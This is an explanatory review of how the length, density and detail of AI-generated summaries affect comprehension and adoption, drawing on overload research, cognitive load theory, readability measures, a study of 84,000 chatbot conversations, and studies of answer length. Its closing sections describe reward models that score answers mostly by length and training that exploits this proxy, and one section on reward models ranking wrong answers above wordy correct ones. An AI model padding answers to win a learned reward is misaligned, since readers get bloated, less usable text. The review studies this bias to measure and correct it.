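# Information overload from AI-generated summaries and explanations: how length and detail affect understanding and use

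## What information overload is, and what it means to adopt an AI system

Information overload occurs when a person has more information to process than they can process in the time available. Researchers have studied it for more than half a century, in managers reading reports, accountants predicting bankruptcies and shoppers comparing brands. It can now also arise when people use AI systems to summarise documents, analyse cases and explain answers, because these systems produce a page almost as easily as a sentence. The reader still has to get through the page, and a reader who often finds that hard may stop using the system.

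Suppose a doctor has five minutes before her next patient, a 71-year-old man who wants something stronger for a painful knee. An AI system has summarised his record in two pages, about 1,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she needs a little over four minutes to read it once, which leaves less than a minute to think. The two facts that matter most for her decision are that he takes a blood thinner and that his kidney function fell in the spring, which together make the usual anti-inflammatory tablets risky. The summary mentions the blood thinner in the second paragraph, but the kidney result comes near the bottom of the second page, after a broken wrist and a list of vaccinations.

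The summary's output length is 1,000 words. Its detail is the number of separate facts, reasons and qualifications it contains, however many words they take up, and its information density is how much content a given length of text contains. Comprehension is what the doctor can correctly state, use or judge after reading, which may differ from her feeling of having understood. She is close to overload at 1,000 words and would be overloaded at 1,500, but the same summary would not overload her if she read it the evening before.

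### Load and capacity

The definition of information overload comes from research on organisations. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles from accounting, marketing, organisation science and management information systems. Under what they call the classic definition, overload occurs when a person has to process more information than they can in the time available. Some researchers in their review also consider the kind of information, since novel, ambiguous or complex material can overload a person sooner. Others treat feelings of stress, confusion or pressure as the sign of overload.

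Objective overload and felt overload can differ. A doctor can miss the kidney result and feel well informed, or feel swamped and still choose the right drug. Surveys measure the feeling, which does not simply rise with the amount of information. In *Stop Fiddling With Your Phone and Go Offline*, Lassila, Aledavood and colleagues (2026) tracked 277 German residents for seven months, logged 13.8 million events on their computers and phones, and asked them in four rounds of surveys how overloaded they felt. Time on the web predicted overload weakly on phones and not at all on desktop computers. Highly overloaded people differed from others more in their use of devices in short, repeated bursts than in their time online. Hours online are a rough measure of information received, but the result suggests that overload should not be inferred from volume alone.

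Eppler and Mengis traced overload to the information, the person, the task, the organisation and its technology, usually in combination. A long summary, for example, causes fewer problems in a clinic with longer gaps between patients. Overloaded people have trouble picking out what is relevant, ignore large amounts of material, lose track of how details relate to the whole, take longer to decide and decide less accurately. Some become overconfident. Early experiments on decision accuracy had conflicting results, partly because of problems with their methods, but by 2003 Eppler and Mengis saw wide agreement that a heavy load can harm performance.

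*Dealing with information overload*, a newer review by Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti (2023), reports links between overload and strain, burnout and lower job satisfaction, and rates the evidence for remedies as mixed. Eppler and Mengis's list of remedies included automatic summarisers, the kind of tool that produced the doctor's two pages.

### The inverted-U hypothesis

A doctor with no summary would also decide badly. The psychologists Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert proposed in a 1967 book that performance rises with the amount of information, reaches a peak and then falls. This relationship is called the inverted U because a graph of performance against information has the shape of an upside-down U.

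The idea of information overload drew on war games. *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023) describes a 1965 experiment in which groups received differing amounts of information while making decisions about the invasion of an island. The experimenters counted "integrations", meaning decisions that built on one another. Groups of people who had scored high on tests of abstract thinking made more integrations than groups of low scorers, but both kinds of group made the most integrations when given the same amount of information.

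Streufert's *Load Effects on the Use of Strategy in Motivated Personnel* reports a series of such simulations with 20 groups. Participants received between 2 and 25 items of information in each half-hour period. Planning was best at 10 items, or one every three minutes, and worse with more or fewer. Participants reported the most stress when items came every two minutes or faster, but stress was also high when items came six or more minutes apart.

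Not every task produces the curve. Streufert also had people steer a scoop through an on-screen maze while dodging 2, 4, 6 or 8 moving objects. Their planning got worse as the number of objects increased, with no peak in the middle. When experimenters lowered participants' motivation in the complex simulation, the effects of load shrank considerably.

The original experiment counted how many items people linked, but Hartmann and Weißenberger point out that people can link more items without deciding any better if the items add nothing useful. They draw on an analysis by the accounting researcher E. R. Iselin, in which each relevant fact reduces uncertainty, by a smaller amount each time, but also uses up processing capacity. Decision quality peaks when the next fact would take up capacity that matters more than the uncertainty it removes. Irrelevant information uses capacity without reducing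 uncertainty, because the reader must still filter it out, so on this analysis quality falls from the first irrelevant item. In the doctor's summary, the kidney result would therefore improve the decision, while mentioning the broken wrist would make it slightly worse, however short the summary is.

Across the accounting studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed, accuracy tended to fall once information load passed a threshold, while decision time and the feeling of overload increased. Most of the studies that examined confidence found no significant link between it and load. People may therefore feel just as confident when a heavy load makes their decisions worse, which matters for any argument that poor comprehension leads to dissatisfaction.

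### Cognitive load theory

The inverted U mainly concerns the amount of information. Cognitive load theory, an approach to teaching that dates from the 1980s, explains why two texts of the same length can make very different demands on a reader. The theory is based on working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. Working memory has a small capacity, and *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites estimates of about seven and about four units of information.

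Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, trace difficulty to "element interactivity", the number of pieces a person must keep in mind at once to understand something. A list of vaccinations may be long, but the doctor can read each line without having to remember the others. The painkiller question is short but harder, because she has to weigh the proposed drug, the blood thinner, the kidney result and the patient's age together.

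What counts as one piece of information depends on the reader. Sweller and colleagues give the example of the word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as a single unit but a beginner has to assemble from many marks on the page. The limits of working memory apply to new information and largely disappear for material that a person has organised in long-term memory. An experienced doctor may recognise the painkiller problem as one familiar pattern, while a student has to keep four separate facts in mind.

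The theory separates intrinsic load, which comes from the subject, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. Intrinsic load changes only if the task changes or the reader learns more. Whoever writes or designs the text controls the extraneous load. Both draw on the same working memory, so effort used to find the kidney result on page two is not available for judging what it means. Shortening a summary helps when it removes the need to search. It can backfire when it removes an explanation that a newcomer needed or packs the same facts into denser sentences.

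Writers sometimes conflate cognitive load with information overload. Arnold and colleagues, for instance, use cognitive load theory to define overload as more information than working memory can hold. The two should be distinguished because a doctor can run out of time reading easy material that never strains her working memory, and can struggle with a single dense sentence even when she has plenty of time.

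Cognitive load theory has some gaps as a guide to AI text. It concerns learning more than quick decisions, and Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the early experiments did not measure load directly. Instead, researchers predicted that a presentation designed to reduce load would improve learning, and took the improvement as support for the theory.

Evidence from real conversations supports its claim that length alone explains little. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health with ChatGPT and Gemini, looking for users who repeated a request or said that an answer had confused them. Neither was consistently more common with longer answers. These signs miss readers who misunderstand without saying so, such as a doctor who misreads a summary and moves on.

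### Five outcomes that studies run together

Suppose the long summary does tax the doctor. Several things might follow, and studies often measure one of them and draw conclusions about another.

| Outcome | What a study records | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of two answers a person picks | She picks the two-page summary over a half-page one |
| Satisfaction | A rating of the experience | She gives the summary four out of five |
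| Reliance | Whether a person acts on one particular output, correct or not | She prescribes on the strength of it |
| Intention to use | What a person says they will do | She tells a survey that she will keep using the system |
| Continued use | What a person does over weeks or months | She still opens the summaries half a year later |

Adoption means starting to use a system and making it part of one's regular practice, so only continued use fully demonstrates it. Someone who compares two answers for half a minute may prefer the one that looks more thorough, but find answers like it tiresome to read every morning. Adoption also differs from reliance. A doctor may act on a summary because she has no time to check it, and if the summary is wrong, her reliance is a failure even though a usage log would show an active user.

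Measures such as decision quality, speed and confidence can diverge. *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* (Chervany and Dickson, 1974) compared people who received production data in standard formats with people who received the same data condensed into simple statistics. There were only 22 participants, all graduate business students, who spent a weekend planning output for a simulated factory. Those with the condensed data made better decisions but took longer and were less confident in them, so a study that measured only confidence would have favored the standard reports.

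Giving up on a system is also a matter of degree. Compensis (2026), in *Information Overload in Information Seeking with Conversational Agents*, surveyed 50 people in Germany about using chatbots to find information. Those who reported more overload also rated themselves as more likely to interrupt their use when an answer was too detailed (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but no more likely to switch to another tool (0.04). When asked how they cope with overly complex or misleading answers, 29 of 45 people said they ask follow-up questions, 25 said they shorten the answer, and 8 said they stop using the chatbot entirely. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the difference between interrupting use and switching tools is large enough to take seriously.

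### The technology acceptance model

The best-known account of why people take up software is the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis set out in 1989. In the model, two beliefs raise a person's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which the person believes the system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe using it would be free of effort. Perceived ease of use also raises intention indirectly, because people tend to find a system more useful when it takes less effort to use.

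In one of Davis's two 1989 studies, current use of the software correlated at 0.63 with how useful people found it and at 0.45 with how easy they found it to use. However, people reported their own use, so these figures cannot show that beliefs predict recorded behaviour.

Extra detail can raise usefulness while lowering ease. A simplified version of the model makes the trade-off explicit. Let *D* be the amount of detail in an output, *E* its perceived ease of use, *U* its perceived usefulness and *I* the intention to use the system, and let the small letters be positive numbers for the strength of each effect:

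*E* = −*mD*

*U* = *kD* + *cE*

*I* = *aU* + *bE*

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

*I* = [*ak* − (*b* + *ac*)*m*] *D*

More detail strengthens the intention only while *ak* is larger than (*b* + *ac*)*m*. The added usefulness has to outweigh the added effort, which weakens the intention both directly and by making the system seem less useful. The value of *k* varies from fact to fact. It is large for the kidney result and close to zero for the tenth vaccination. Once *k* has dropped far enough, each further fact weakens the intention, so the curve rises and then falls, much like the inverted U.

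The model is based on users' perceptions, which may not match how much they understand. For example, a two-page summary can look thorough to a doctor who has read a third of it. As summaries get longer, she may think they are more useful while understanding less of them, and she will keep using them.

### The argument in four steps

In the argument that long AI outputs hold back adoption, excess text reduces comprehension, which reduces willingness to use the system, which in turn reduces use. If excess text affects use only in this way, the size of the whole effect is the product of the three links. Three links of 0.4 each, a respectable size in behavioural research, give a total effect of 0.064, and a study would need about 1,900 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even solid proof that long answers confuse people would therefore be weak evidence about whether they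 abandon the system.

1. *AI outputs often exceed what the task needs.* This would be wrong if cutting typical outputs removed facts that readers go on to need, or if readers wanted more as often as they wanted less. Complaints do run in both directions. Of 45 people in the survey by Compensis, 28 had met irrelevant details and 16 had met answers that were too short.

2. *Excess text impairs comprehension.* The evidence against it would be an experiment in which people with the longer version, and no extra time, answer as many questions correctly and catch as many errors as people with the shorter one. Both versions must contain the facts that the questions call for, or the comparison tests missing information instead of surplus text. The experimenters also have to check what readers know, since a reader's own verdict that a text was clear is a poor substitute.

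3. *Readers who struggle become less willing to use the system.* Researchers often measure this as discontinuance intention, a person's stated intention to use a system less or to stop, and Wang and colleagues cite one experiment in which longer chatbot dialogue raised it by way of cognitive load. The step fails if readers who understood less still rate the system as highly as before, or if they ask for a shorter answer and think no worse of it.

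4. *That unwillingness reduces actual use.* Usage logs would count against this if people who said they meant to stop carried on at the same rate. They might have little choice, for example where a hospital has built the summaries into its records software. A fall in use would not prove the step either, unless researchers could rule out wrong answers, price or a better competitor as the reason.

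## Length, density and detail: how they differ and how they are measured

A reader who calls a summary too long may object to the number of words or to the number of facts. An editor can save the reader time by cutting filler without losing information, but cutting facts may remove one the reader needs.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose the AI system has to tell the doctor that the usual tablets are risky for her patient. It could do so in any of these ways:

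| Version | Text | Words | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | His kidney function fell this spring, and he takes a blood thinner, so ibuprofen is risky for him. | 18 | 5 |
| Padded | There are a number of points in the record that are worth bearing in mind. The first is that his kidney function fell this spring. It is also important to note that he takes a blood thinner. Taking all of this into account, it is therefore the case that ibuprofen is risky for him. | 54 | 5 |
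| Dense | With apixaban and an eGFR down from 71 to 44 since March, ibuprofen risks bleeding and kidney injury. | 18 | 8 |

The fact counts follow a rule described in *Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech* (2017), under which each separate idea answers one yes-or-no question. The brief version answers five: whether the patient's kidney function fell, whether it fell this spring, whether he takes a blood thinner, whether ibuprofen is risky for him, and whether his kidneys and the blood thinner explain that risk. The padded version answers the same five in three times as many words. The dense version answers eight, because it adds the kidney readings before and after the fall and names two dangers instead of one general risk.

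Padding adds reading time. At 240 words a minute, the brief version takes 4.5 seconds to read and the padded one takes 13.5. A difference of nine seconds hardly matters, but if a whole record were padded at the same rate, one minute of reading would become three.

The dense version is no longer than the brief one, and whether it is a burden depends on the reader. The doctor knows that apixaban is a blood thinner and that eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. She may also need the figure of 44 to choose another drug. The patient's daughter would have to look up both terms, then work out that the danger of bleeding comes from apixaban and that the falling eGFR is the reason for concern about the kidneys.

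Harrag, Sabil and colleagues (2024), in *Propositional density*, define density as the number of ideas divided by the number of words. By that definition, the brief version scores 0.28, the padded one 0.09 and the dense one 0.44. Their review cites reading experiments that support the concern about density. When researchers raised the number of ideas and kept the number of words constant, people read the texts more slowly and recalled less of them.

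AI summaries can also differ in density while staying the same length. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise 100 news articles and then rewrite each summary four times, adding names and other specifics without adding length. The summaries stayed at about 70 words while the average number of specifics rose from 6.4 to 12.1. Four of the researchers then chose the best of the five versions for each article. The sparsest received 8 per cent of the votes and the densest 16 per cent, with the rest going to the three in between. The judges often disagreed, and they chose the versions they liked, so the result does not show which version readers would understand best.

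### The measures and what they leave out

Word count is the simplest measure of output length, and it is identical for the brief and dense versions. For a conversation, researchers also have to choose between average answer length and total length. Ten 200-word answers have the same average length as one, but they take ten times as long to read.

The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, uses the length of sentences and words:

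*Reading ease* = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. The brief version scores about 71 and the dense one about 19, counting its numbers and abbreviation as they are spoken. The padded version scores highest, at 82, because filler consists mostly of short, common words.

The formula does not measure how hard the ideas are. The instruction "Do not stop the pill if the test is high, but do if it was low when he was not on it" has only one-syllable words and scores about 100, but most people would have to read it twice.

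Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability measures with people's judgments of plain-language summaries. Most correlated poorly with those judgments, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which is closely related to Flesch's original score. Language models did better, and the best reached a correlation of 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that model-based measures matched human ratings more closely than formulas did.

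Neither approach predicts well how easily people read. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news paragraphs in an original or a simplified version. Simplification reduced the time readers' eyes rested on each word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 milliseconds for others. Formulas, language models and commercial systems used in schools all predicted poorly which passages became easier to read. How unexpected each word was, given the words before it, was a better predictor.

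These weaknesses call for some caution about *Not too long do read* (2025), which tested very short AI summaries of scientific papers. The summaries scored as harder to read than both human-written summaries and the papers' own abstracts on all seven readability formulas. This fits the idea that short texts can be dense, but the formulas cannot show that readers understood less.

Lexical diversity is the variety of a text's vocabulary. The simplest version divides the number of different words by the number of all words, but that share falls as a text grows, since any writer has to reuse words such as "the". Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis tested an alternative, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010). A program goes through the text word by word. Each time the share of different words drops below 0.72, it counts one "factor" and starts afresh,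 with a fraction of a factor for any stretch left over at the end. It then does the same backwards:

*MTLD* = words ÷ average number of factors in the two passes

A 300-word answer with four factors in each direction scores 75. A summary that switches between "kidney function", "renal capacity" and "eGFR" scores higher than one that keeps to a single term, but it can be less clear because the reader has to realise that all three refer to much the same thing. The measure is unstable in short texts, so *PSI-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of simulated patients, applies it only to conversations with at least 100 words from the patient. The brief version above repeats no word, so it has zero factors and no score.

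Some researchers estimate information density from parts of speech:

*Density ratio* = content words ÷ function words

The ratio of content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) to function words (all other words) puts the three versions in the wrong order. The brief version has 10 content words and 8 function words, a ratio of 1.25. The padded version has 27 of each, a ratio of 1. The dense version has 8 content words and 10 function words, a ratio of only 0.8, because numbers and words such as "from" and "since" count as function words. The ratio would be steadier over a whole answer than over 18 words, but it still wouldn't count facts, so a study that uses it and finds no effect of density may not have measured density.

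Formatting density is the number of visual elements for every 30 words:

*Formatting density* = 30 × elements ÷ words

An answer of 300 words with ten bullet points, two headings and three bold phrases scores 1.5, whether the bold phrases mark the kidney result or the broken wrist.

### Signs of difficulty in 84,000 conversations

Wang and colleagues applied all five measures to conversations that people had for their own purposes. They used the ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025 of 2,626 Americans, whom a data company had paid to share them. The analysis covers about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health, some 97 per cent of them with ChatGPT. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the sample, in which 58 per cent of the American participants were between 18 and 34, twice the share in the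 adult population.

To find repeated prompts, the researchers stripped out common words, thanks and greetings, and merged medical synonyms. They then compared each prompt with every earlier one in the conversation. The similarity score was the largest of three numbers:

- how closely the two strings of characters matched
- the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both prompts together
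- 0.85 times the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter prompt

Two prompts counted as a repeat if they scored 0.72 or more and shared at least two words. This rule detects repeated questions, but it also counts some follow-up questions as repeats. For example, "ibuprofen dose" and a later "ibuprofen dose with kidney disease" score 0.85 because the second prompt contains every word of the first, although it is a new and better question. *WildReward* (2026), which extracts feedback from real conversations to train AI systems, treats relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction.

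To detect requests for clarification, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to identify messages in which users said they did not understand the AI's answer, as opposed to the subject. The model scored 0.971 out of 1 on held-out examples. This score may overstate how well it works, because GPT-5.5 wrote 78 per cent of the examples of such confusion, while people wrote all the examples of messages that needed no clarification. The model could have distinguished the two partly by GPT-5.5's writing style.

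The researchers then used logistic regression, which relates the odds of an event to several factors at once. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. In simplified form, with *b* standing for the strength of each effect:

log(*odds of a repeat*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *length* + *b*₂ × *reading ease* + *b*₃ × *formatting* + *b*₄ × *diversity* + *b*₅ × *density* + *controls*

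The researchers controlled for the topic, the user's aim, the product, and the length and reading ease of the user's prompts. They also accounted for similarity between conversations by the same person. To ensure that causes came before effects, they measured only the text before the first repeat or request for clarification. If a conversation had neither, they measured all of it.

An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a predictor rises by one unit, so 1 means no change. The table shows results for the main predictors and for several user aims. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

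| Predictor | Repeats, finance | Repeats, health | Clarification, finance | Clarification, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more word in the average answer | 0.997 | 0.997 | (1.00) | 1.00 |
| One more point of reading ease | (1.00) | (1.00) | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| One more formatting element per 30 words | 1.10 | 1.12 | (0.91) | 0.78 |
| One more point of lexical diversity | 0.99 | 0.99 | (1.00) | (1.00) |
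| One more unit of the density ratio | (1.01) | (0.98) | (1.02) | (0.96) |
| User wants a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| User wants to learn a topic | 1.80 | (0.99) | 2.57 | 1.31 |
| User wants complex research | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.28 | (1.22) |
| Gemini instead of ChatGPT | 4.06 | 3.89 | 2.80 | 2.42 |

The odds ratio of 0.997 applies to each word, so over 100 extra words it compounds to about 0.74. Longer answers therefore went with noticeably fewer repeated prompts, but they had almost no relationship with requests for clarification. In health, heavier formatting went with more repeated prompts and fewer requests for clarification, which suggests that the two signs reflect different kinds of trouble.

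The user's goal often mattered more than how the answer looked on the page. People looking up a fact had less trouble, and people trying to learn about finance had much more. The largest ratios were for which chatbot people used. Wang and colleagues caution against reading these ratios as a comparison of quality, since people chose their own chatbot, but the five measures clearly leave out something important to these conversations.

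Half of the 12 models also allowed the effect of one feature to depend on another. In both finance and health, varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts when answers were short, and this advantage shrank as answers grew longer. In finance it disappeared at about 600 words and then slightly reversed. In these models, the effect of one more point of diversity on the log odds is

*b*₄ + *b*₆ × *length*

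If *b*₄ were −0.01 and *b*₆ were 0.0000167, an answer scoring 30 points higher on diversity would have 18 per cent lower odds of a repeat at 200 words and the same odds at 600. These values are only illustrative, but they show why an interaction can matter even when its published odds ratio rounds to 1.00. Wang and colleagues warn against treating 600 words as a general threshold.

In the finance data, longer answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when the density ratio was low, but more when it was high. The health data showed no significant pattern of this kind.

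### Hard questions and silent readers

The study is observational, so something else may explain the link between length and repeats. Question difficulty is one candidate, since hard questions tend to draw long answers and leave people confused. The controls for topic and aim only partly account for it. But uncontrolled difficulty would make long answers look worse than they are, so it cannot explain why they were associated with fewer repeats.

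Counting repeat questions could make long answers look clearer than short ones even when they confuse more readers, because some confused readers give up without asking again. Suppose short answers confuse 100 of 1,000 readers and long answers confuse 200 of 1,000. If 60 per cent of the confused readers ask again after a short answer but only 25 per cent do so after a long one, the short answers produce 60 repeat questions and the long ones 50.

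Users in such records often don't say whether an answer helped. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), 49 of 67 episodes of shopping advice contained no relevant later message from the user, so nobody could tell whether the advice had worked. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding out why AI agents fail their users, counts an abruptly abandoned session or a sudden change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction, but Wang and colleagues count neither. Many silent users will have left because they had what they needed, and chat records alone cannot distinguish them from those who gave up.

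The number of prompts is a related problem, because a conversation with only one prompt cannot contain a repeat. The full set of histories averages about 2.8 prompts per conversation, and the models do not control for this number. If long answers tend to end conversations, for good or bad reasons, they leave fewer chances to ask again and so appear to cause less trouble.

Splitting the histories into conversations may also have hidden some repeats. In sessions of more than ten prompts, the researchers marked the start of a new conversation wherever consecutive prompts had no distinctive words in common. If a confused user rephrased a question entirely, it could therefore be counted as the start of a new conversation instead of a repeat.

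The results count against a simple rule that longer answers bring more visible complaints. They don't show whether excess text impairs comprehension, because the researchers never tested what people understood. The finance and health results are also not fully independent. The study had 1,745 finance users and 1,558 health users among 2,626 people, so at least 677 people must have contributed to both.

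### The complexity budget

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a "conversational complexity budget". The idea is that length, density, vocabulary and difficult wording all draw on the same limited capacity, so a reader can cope with a lot of one when there is little of the others. A simple way to write it is that difficulty starts when

*demand of length* + *demand of density* + *demand of vocabulary* + *demand of wording* > *capacity*

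The idea extends cognitive load theory from single texts to conversations. On this view, a newcomer to investing may be able to follow a longer answer if each sentence introduces only one idea. Wang and colleagues call the budget a heuristic and say they did not measure capacity.

Their data only partly fit the idea of a budget. The finance result on density fits, since length did more harm when the text was dense. For the vocabulary result, spare capacity could explain why varied vocabulary does no harm in a short answer, but it went with fewer repeats, so we would also have to assume that variety brings some benefit.

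The result for reading ease does not fit the idea that length and hard wording draw on one budget, which predicts that long answers in hard wording should cause the most trouble. In finance, longer answers were associated with more requests for clarification when the wording was easy and with fewer when it was hard. Wang and colleagues reply that easy wording can still express demanding ideas. That is true, but it means the Flesch score is too weak a measure of demand for this result to support the budget idea.

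The vocabulary pattern also has more ordinary explanations. A short answer with little variety may be a refusal or a stock reply, and people naturally ask again after those. Lexical diversity is also unreliable in very short answers. The budget remains a reasonable hypothesis, but these conversations can be explained without it.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying length and density independently, ensuring that every answer addresses the question, and testing what readers understand. If length and density draw on the same limited capacity in readers, the same increase in density should reduce understanding more in a long answer than in a short one. If refusals and stock replies produced the vocabulary pattern, the pattern should disappear when they are excluded.

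## Why AI systems write more than readers need

To test whether AI outputs often contain more than a task requires, researchers need a standard for how much is enough. For factual questions, an obvious standard is the answer a person would write.

### How much of an answer goes beyond the question

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce the electricity that long answers use. They asked 12 language models 1,024 questions from each of five collections and compared the answers with reference answers, most of which people had written. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words) for four of the models.

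| Questions | Reference answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed instructions (Dolly) | 68 | 78 | 123 | 540 | 1,445 |
| Google searches (GooAQ) | 27 | 63 | 142 | 535 | 1,334 |
| Bing searches (MS MARCO) | 23 | 40 | 128 | 683 | 1,620 |
| Plots of novels (NarrativeQA) | 7 | 23 | 45 | 672 | 1,216 |
| News tweets (TweetQA) | 4 | 13 | 23 | 395 | 1,672 |

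GPT-4o mini wrote about two to six times as much as the reference. Phi-3-mini came close to the researchers' cutoff of about 2,000 tokens, which suggests that it often failed to stop, a malfunction that has little to do with how thorough an answer should be.

Two of the researchers then labelled the text of 500 answers by purpose. On average, 42 per cent of the text was the minimal answer, 21 per cent was additional helpful information, 18 per cent was irrelevant, 11.5 per cent was explanation and about 5 per cent was pleasantries such as offers of further help. The rest repeated earlier points. Phi-3 and Llama 3 models produced much of the irrelevant text. Without the irrelevant text, the minimal answer would make up about half of the total, and added information and explanation another 40 per cent. When a model works properly, most of the text beyond the minimal answer is facts and reasons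 that some readers would want.

The reference answers may be shorter than some readers want, since someone who asks a question that can be answered in four tokens may still want to know why the answer is true. The researchers also left out questions of opinion, because it is hard to say how short a good answer to those could be. The 42 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied to a summary of a patient's record. The models date from 2023 and 2024, although the newer ones added more information and explanation than the older ones. The simple instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" removed much of the surplus, shortening answers by about 60 per cent on average.

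In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) judged newer models' answers against the user's instructions. They wrote 1,024 questions that each have several correct explanations, and asked for only one kind. For example, a question might ask only for economic explanations of why Rome fell. On the simplest questions, GPT-5 gave 92.5 per cent of the explanations requested, but these made up only 44 per cent of the explanations in its answers. If a model gave every correct explanation to every question, the requested ones would make up 41.4 per cent of the total. Many of the ten models tested scored about the same or lower.

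Kim and Kim also gave the models documents containing only the relevant facts. Answers shrank by 29.5 per cent on average, but on the simplest questions the models were hardly more selective and instead fitted several perspectives into fewer words. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed with human annotators on 82.7 per cent of a sample of decisions. The questions also make it easy for models to stray, so ordinary requests probably produce less unwanted material.

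Both studies support the first step for factual and explanatory questions, but potential readers were not asked in either study whether they would have preferred shorter answers.

### How training can lengthen answers

After a language model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers, developers commonly train it further on people's preferences. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages:

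1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the ones raters picked tend to score higher.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a simple formula. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

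*chance that A wins* = exp(*a*) ÷ [exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)]

Suppose a reward model has learned to add up an answer's relevance, on a scale of 0 to 10, and half a point for every 100 words. It scores two answers to the doctor's question about painkillers:

| Answer | Relevance | Words | Points for length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| Long | 8.5 | 500 | 2.5 | 11 |

On relevance alone, the long answer would win 38 per cent of comparisons. With the points for length, it wins 73 per cent.

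The third stage can turn this moderate advantage into a strong tendency to write the long answer. In theory, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of each answer by exp(*score* ÷ *β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the model originally wrote the two answers equally often and *β* is 0.25, the odds of the long one become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the model writes it 98 per cent of the time.

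In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a model's gain in reward during training came from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. On one set, in which human raters had compared answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2 per cent of the gain remained, so almost all of it came from writing more. The share that remained was 27 per cent for a set of AI-generated conversations and 53 per cent for technical questions, where upvotes had decided which answer was better.

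Raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model exaggerated that preference. For the general questions, it predicted the rater's choice 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, yet its scores had a 0.72 correlation with answer length. After the researchers balanced the comparisons by length, that correlation vanished and accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, so the model seems to have learned mostly to score answers by their length.

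Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. The model trained this way beat its starting version in 56 per cent of comparisons on the general questions, against 58 per cent after normal training. AI systems judged these comparisons in place of human raters, and they may favour length themselves. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. The researchers suspect that rewarding length while penalising drift from the starting model taught the model to write more descriptive answers. If so, the judges were responding to more than the word count.

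### Length bias from 2024 to 2026

Length bias is the tendency of human or automated raters to score longer answers higher regardless of their quality. It can distort both the training of models and comparisons between finished ones. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a GPT-4 model to choose between a tested model's answer and a baseline answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise and 64.3 per cent when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

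Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a regression to the judge's choices:

log(*odds of winning*) = *model* + *b* × tanh(*scaled difference in length*) + *instruction*

The first term measures how good the model is, and the last measures how hard each instruction is. The tanh function flattens out, so another 100 words matter less when the difference in length is already large. When the researchers set that difference to zero and recalculated the win rate, the same GPT-4 model's range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

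The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. As Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, those voters probably have biases of their own, so the corrected benchmark may still reward some unnecessary length.

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem they produced a correct answer (171 words on average), a wordier correct answer (477 words) and a wrong answer (184 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in either version. None of the five did. An older model did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answers but much better with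 the wordy ones. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove any preference for length, scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was wordy.

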